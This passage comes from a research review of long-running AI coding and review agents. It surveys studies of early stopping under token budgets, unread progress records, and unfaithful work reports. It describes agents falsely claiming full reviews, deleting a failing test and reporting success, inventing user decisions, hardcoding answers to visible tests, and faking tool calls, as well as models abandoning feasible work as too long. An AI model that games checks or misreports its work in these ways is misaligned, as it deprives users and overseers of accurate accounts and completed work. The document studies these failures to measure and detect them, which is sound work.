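The improvement may reflect better training. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, Opus 4.5 does not receive the automatic countdown that Sonnet 4.5 does. If that was also true when Anthropic tested it, the habit may have faded partly because the model received no reminders of the limit. Testing Opus 4.5 with a countdown, or Sonnet 4.5 without one, would help separate these explanations.

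### When awareness of a limit leads to early stopping

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same habit in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the work required can be calculated. Moving a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. Six models attempted 270 puzzles, all of which fitted within their output limits. A panel of language models then flagged reasoning that described the task as too long to complete.

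The share of failed attempts that the researchers attributed to this worry ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. After controlling for the model and the number of disks, attempts that expressed the worry were 15 percentage points less likely to succeed, and those that did succeed had answers that were 54% longer.

Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. Models that expressed the worry overestimated their token use by 24% on average, while the others underestimated theirs by 19%. However, the researchers asked for these estimates after the attempt, so they cannot show that a wrong estimate caused a model to give up. A model that had just abandoned a puzzle as too long might also have given a high estimate to be consistent with that decision.

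Training another model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful reasoning that never mentioned running out of room roughly halved how often this worry appeared on seven-disk puzzles, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. Persistence alone was usually not enough to solve the puzzle. The tests used single answers without tools, and only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures involved the worry, so the results may not explain that model's behaviour in long agent runs.

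In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) studied current agents that could replace part of their history with a summary and keep working as their context filled. The harness showed each agent what share of its context it had used and warned it near the limit. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly responded to the first warning by summarising, while Claude Opus 5.5 mostly wrapped up and gave its answer. Across all the limits tested, Opus summarised its history in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others.

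Opus 5.5 is a much later model than Opus 4.5, so the Opus line had not permanently stopped wrapping up early. Finishing may sometimes have been sensible, because a run that repeatedly exceeded the limit counted as wrong. But at tight limits, Opus did worse when it managed its own context than when the harness summarised for it. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, answered 56% of questions correctly when it managed its own context and only 21% when the harness summarised.

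A single instruction also changed how the agents responded to the same display. When told to consider summarising only after using 85% of the window, most waited until about then. Without that instruction, and with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi first summarised at a median of 29% and Opus at 16%. Summarising early seems to have lowered scores, since Kimi and DeepSeek were about 8 points below the harness-managed version at limits of 128,000 tokens or more.

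These cases suggest that a displayed limit mainly affects an agent's willingness to continue. A large remaining budget encourages the agent to keep going, as with the Budget Tracker, and a small one encourages it to stop, as with Sonnet 4.5, whether or not the work is done. Early stopping becomes more likely when the agent underestimates its remaining budget, treats ending the run as its only possible response, or has no guidance on how close to the limit it should get. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same half-finished job, with enough real budget to finish it, and varying only the remaining budget displayed.

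### Controlling the cost and forecasting the rest

If the aim is only to control spending, the agent doesn't need to judge anything. Claude's task budget is a target that the model can overshoot, but Anthropic also offers an enforced cap (Avilla, 2026, *Budgets*). The platform adds up a session's cost and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap. The files and conversation remain, and the user can raise the cap to let the agent continue. But an agent one step from finishing and one that is hopelessly stuck will both pause at the same figure, so the user still has to find out which it is.

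Token use on similar past tasks can give a better forecast than the agent's own estimate. Anthropic advises developers to run a representative sample of tasks without a budget, record how many tokens each one uses, and start with a budget large enough for 99% of them.

The harness can also extrapolate from the current job. Lin and colleagues compared the models' warehouse forecasts with a formula that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far. The models were usually better at predicting storage space, but the formula was often just as good at predicting total cost. Every warehouse run lasted exactly 12 turns, which gave the formula an advantage it wouldn't have on most jobs.

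For a job with a target number, a verified ledger can supply the missing measure of progress. In the invoice job, 100 submissions produced 82 accepted invoices, or 0.82 per submission. At that rate, the remaining 18 would take about 22 submissions, which fits within the 30 that are left. This forecast requires both the budget and the ledger, and can be made without relying on the agent's own estimate. The figure of 22 would be too low if the eight rejected invoices need several attempts each.

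## Do agents ignore the records or fill them in falsely?

A forecast based on a ledger and a budget helps only if the entries are true and someone uses them. An agent can ignore the ledger. It can write an entry the evidence doesn't support, such as "INV-042 accepted" when the accounting system never replied. It can also change the ledger, or the standard the work must meet, so that unfinished work passes, for instance by deleting invoice 42 from the list.

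All of these can be honest mistakes. An agent may write the same false entry because it has forgotten about a rejection or only to make the ledger look complete. "Gaming" is a fair word only when there is evidence that the agent was trying to get the mark rather than do the work.

### Records left unread

Agents sometimes repeat steps that a visible list marks as done, and they may hardly use records they have to request. Fan and colleagues tested a harness that replaced long tool results with short stubs as the context filled, stored the originals elsewhere, and gave the agent a tool for fetching them. They ran 64 combinations of model, benchmark, window size and compaction method with this tool, and in 36 of them no agent ever called it. Agents averaged 0.54 calls per task with a context window of 32,000 tokens and 0.007 with 128,000.

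The smallest model made nearly all the calls, and fetching the originals did not clearly help. In 32 comparisons with a harness that permanently discarded the same material, the success rate was higher in 15, lower in 14 and equal in three. The model that used the tool most made 4.3 calls per command-line task and scored 3.4 points lower than without it.

This is weak evidence about progress records because the stored material was raw tool output, which an agent can often recover by reopening a file or rerunning a command. A progress record may be the agent's only source for a decision made 200 steps ago.

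*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) looks at what agents ask for when they do search their own history. It starts from a session in which Qwen3.8-27B had to fix the stray line breaks that appeared when a user copied text out of Pi, a coding program. The agent found a way to intercept Pi's copy function and decided to use it. Before the agent had written any of that code, its context filled up and the harness compacted it. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

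Woolford and Suzuki restarted this session many times from just before compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs. With Pi's standard summary it did so in 13 of 35 runs, and with a popular add-on in 12 of 35. Their method keeps everything the agent wrote to the user, shows the agent what kinds of material are missing, and lets it query the full history. With this method, the agent carried out its plan in 24 of 35 runs.

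Agents used the history in this test. Under Woolford and Suzuki's method, they queried it in 26 of the 35 runs, 37 times in total. But 29 of the queries were for exact tool output, such as an earlier test command, and only eight were about the design or earlier decisions. Six of those eight returned the lost plan, and agents then carried it out in five of the six runs. When Woolford and Suzuki removed the guidance about what was missing, agents again made 37 queries, none of them about the design. The number of runs that kept to the plan fell from 24 to 20, which could be chance.

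One likely reason is that an agent doesn't know to ask for a decision it has forgotten making. This is a single case, and it tested two of its authors' own design choices, though the scorers did not know which method had produced each run. Still, it suggests that an agent should be shown the record of decisions, or at least told that one exists.

The summaries also contained false entries, which agents tended to believe. Of the 35 standard summaries, 26 contained an unqualified claim that the copy function was out of reach. Some agents mistook this claim for their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that the function could not be reached. Twelve agents checked something in the summary, but almost always a minor point about trailing spaces. In these runs, the claim had no clear effect on whether the agent recovered its plan. But in all 20 runs with standard summaries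 using the stronger GPT-6.1 Terra, the summary described the search as finished and the agent abandoned the plan.

Agents may also disregard a user's rules for keeping the record. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes from real coding sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent did. Some developers had asked the agent to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark tasks done only after they approved them, and the agents did not comply, even after repeated complaints. Tang and colleagues do not count these cases separately but include them in the largest category, violations of an explicit instruction, which made up 38% of episodes.

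### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench to measure how often agents report work they did not do. They gave 12 models five review jobs of 100 to 519 documents each, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting 240 files of mathematical proofs. All the material fitted in the context windows of the eight proprietary models, so they did not have to skip anything for lack of room. The prompts asked for a one-page brief and an account of how the agent had scoped its review, and did not pressure the agent to hide anything.

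A file counted as read if a single line found only in that file appeared in any tool result, including those of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Even by this generous measure, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the list of unread files. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. In 52.8%, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

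Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. They checked how many of these each report missed:

| | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 36% | 58% |

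Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Some of this gap may arise because the figures pool five jobs whose defects were not equally hard to find. But skipping files clearly matters. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 2% of the time when they had not.

The agents that admitted gaps in their reviews missed the most. An honest report doesn't mean the review was good, but the user can learn from it that someone still has to look at the rest.

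In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, but because there were fewer incomplete reviews, the number of misleading reports fell by about a third, from 276 to 183.

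When a main agent delegates work, it sees its subagents' reports but may not know what they skipped. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. When it does, it is in effect relying on an unchecked record that another agent wrote.

These rates do not describe ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and scattered the evidence because simpler material did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the jobs mainly against Claude Opus. They used only each agent's tool calls to work out which files it had read, so a harness could do the same and list the unread files beside the report. They did not test whether an agent shown such a list would read those files or correct its claim.

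### Whether the agents know

Smyth and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent. The agent may not have noticed that the transcript contradicted its report. They offer two explanations, both of which place the cause in training. One is that graders could not tell a convincing report from finished work, so training rewarded the report. The other is that the training tasks were so easy that models always did what they said they had done. Training then included no cases where a model claimed work it had not done, and such cases appear only when the work becomes tedious.

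According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave an explanation like the first for why its older model o3 made false claims about its own actions. It said that graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after this change, but 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were still misleading.

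Some false reports look more like careless reading. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the step in its correct form, as though it had recalled the standard argument instead of reading the one it was given. It also wrote that every step was justified, when the faulty step was the only one without a justification. A model that makes this mistake could go through a checklist line by line and still fill it in falsely without meaning to.

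In other cases, the agent's reasoning shows that it knew its work was incomplete. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to convert a set of software tests. It could not get one test to pass, so it removed that test. Its reasoning mentioned the removal, then remarked that most of the core functionality was intact. It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick. The transcript does not show whether the agent meant to hide the deletion.

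### Rates in everyday use

That case comes from a study of 8,600 real sessions by the research organisation Transluce. Most come from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects, and the rest are from Transluce's own staff. A model judged whether each agent had "oversold" its work, meaning a user who read only the agent's messages would think the work was more complete or better tested than the transcript showed.

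Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions but severe overselling in only 1.8%. To count as severe, a case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. A second model then argued in the agent's defense before the rating became final.

In one severe case, an agent had to interview the user about a planned feature and save the answers in a decisions file that later agents were supposed to rely on. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. Each time, the agent named in its reasoning a choice that the user had supposedly made, and it saved these invented choices as settled decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. Transluce rates an invention like this as severe even if the transcript doesn't show what the agent believed.

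In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the work that preceded them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports, and three or more in 13.1%. They also examined 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after users challenged them, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

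Few of the claims were pure inventions, and many accompanied real edits and passing tests. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the previous version. Another agent created four to-do files and reported that the number pending had risen from six to 14. When the user asked how, the agent counted ten files and corrected the total in the project's status file. The false entry looks like an arithmetic mistake.

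Reports also leave out most of what agents do. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) matched the claims in final reports to the tool calls in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. The average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Most of this is ordinary summarising, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Claims are more concerning when the agent never took the action they depend on. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

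Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the agents' plans, including the task lists that some agents kept. When an agent followed its plan, its report resembled the log of its actions. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. A checklist written at the start could therefore influence the final report even when the agent did something else. The comparison sorts actions into six broad types, such as reading or writing, so it can show that a report resembles a plan but not that a particular statement is false.

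The published rates differ mostly because they count different things:

| | Out of all | Share that | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | reports | contain a false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | sessions | contain any overselling | 34.7% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | sessions | contain severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Transluce, own staff | sessions | contain any overselling | 5.7% |
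| Tang and colleagues | developers' objections | concern a misreport | 22.6% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | actions | appear in the report | 9.4% |

The first two figures agree well, but both come from SWE-chat, so they are not independent. SWE-chat's users volunteered to publish their sessions, and more than three quarters of those in Transluce's sample ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer current. Transluce's own staff saw far less overselling, perhaps because they used other models, set other tasks or gave clearer instructions. Tang and colleagues' figure covers only misreports that a developer noticed and complained about, so it does not measure how often agents misreport overall. They found that this share grew over time while objections as a whole became rarer.

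OverclaimBench's 80.4% is higher than any of these because it covers only runs in which the agent had skipped files. Explicit false claims of a full review occurred in 36% of all runs. That is close to the field rates only by coincidence, because the field studies count false claims of every kind.

### When the mark replaces the work

Some agents do alter the record. Transluce describes an orchestrator that saw a subagent fail, did the work itself against its instructions, and marked the subagent's task as a success. In another project, agents wrote entries in execution logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit. These agents clearly broke the rules for the record, but it is less clear whether they were gaming it, because the orchestrator had at least done the work. Transluce attributes many of the severe breaches of review rules to overeagerness, with agents reasoning that a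 change was too small to need the full procedure.

The clearest gaming involves tests, which resemble a checklist because a program turns each one from fail to pass. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with some tests visible and others hidden. Every leading model they tried passed nearly all the visible tests but did systematically worse on the hidden ones. Most of that gap may not be gaming, since an agent can overlook a requirement that no visible test covers. But one agent wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the answers to the visible tests and had no use except to pass them.

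Training can also teach a model to produce signs of success. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. But persuasive text doesn't always fool a judge. In a test Yang and colleagues also cite, a fixed persuasive reply with no information about the task won under 1% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model's answers.

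None of these studies rewarded an agent for the marks it made on a progress record, so we don't know whether doing so would produce false marks. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, rewarding one for the number of items it marks complete and the other for the number a verifier accepts, and then comparing how often each marks unfinished work as done. The risk is plausible for developers who use completed checklists as a training signal, but so far it is only inferred from results with tests and judges.

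Developers have begun to measure how accurately agents report their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours found in coding work. Both measures concern what agents tell users, which may differ from what they write in a ledger.

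### Checking a false entry against the transcript

A defender of records could argue that a false entry is still better than none, because anyone with the transcript can check a specific claim like "INV-042 accepted". The miscounted to-do files support this argument, since the user could question the figure only because the agent had stated one.

Good tools make the checking practical. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and compares each one with the transcript. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact false or unsupported. The same model caught 60% when given only a general request to find unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues based the detector's instructions on types of error they had found earlier, so it may do less well outside SWE-chat.

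Less careful checking can make agents' claims look better supported than they are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the log supported agents' claims, then compared its verdicts on 99 claims with a human reader's. The model found support for 67% of the claims, and the human reader for 36%. The researchers concluded that the model's verdicts were unreliable and left them out of their findings.

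*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the check into the record by linking each item in a reviewer's summary to the transcript steps behind it and separating the agent's claims from what its tools returned. The summary would also show whether a test belonged to the project or was a script the agent wrote for itself, since the agent's own test may be too narrow.

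The transcript has limits as a standard. In the case of the "healthy" service, it contained a genuine report of good health, but a reader would have had to compare version numbers to see that the report was about the old code. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents that build other agents, notes that an entry marked completed in its own logs does not show that the files ended up in the right state. The transcript also has to be authentic. In one incident that the evaluation group METR investigated in 2026, at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls, according to Smyth and colleagues. This is another reason to use logs that the agent cannot overwrite.

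Above all, someone has to check the entry before it causes harm. In Yang and colleagues' cases, the problem came to light because a user challenged it, and dealing with it then took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of their episodes, and in nine out of ten of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. Later agents are unlikely to do better unprompted, since the agents that inherited a wrong summary in Woolford and Suzuki's test mostly checked its minor claims and accepted its main one.

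A reader with little time can check the entries marked done first. In *AgentSWE*, all nine final reports that contradicted the record claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure contradicted it. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent that overrates its work will rarely record a finished item as unfinished. If the pattern holds for ledgers, the 18 invoices that an agent lists as outstanding probably are outstanding, and the reader's time is better spent checking the 82 that it lists as accepted.
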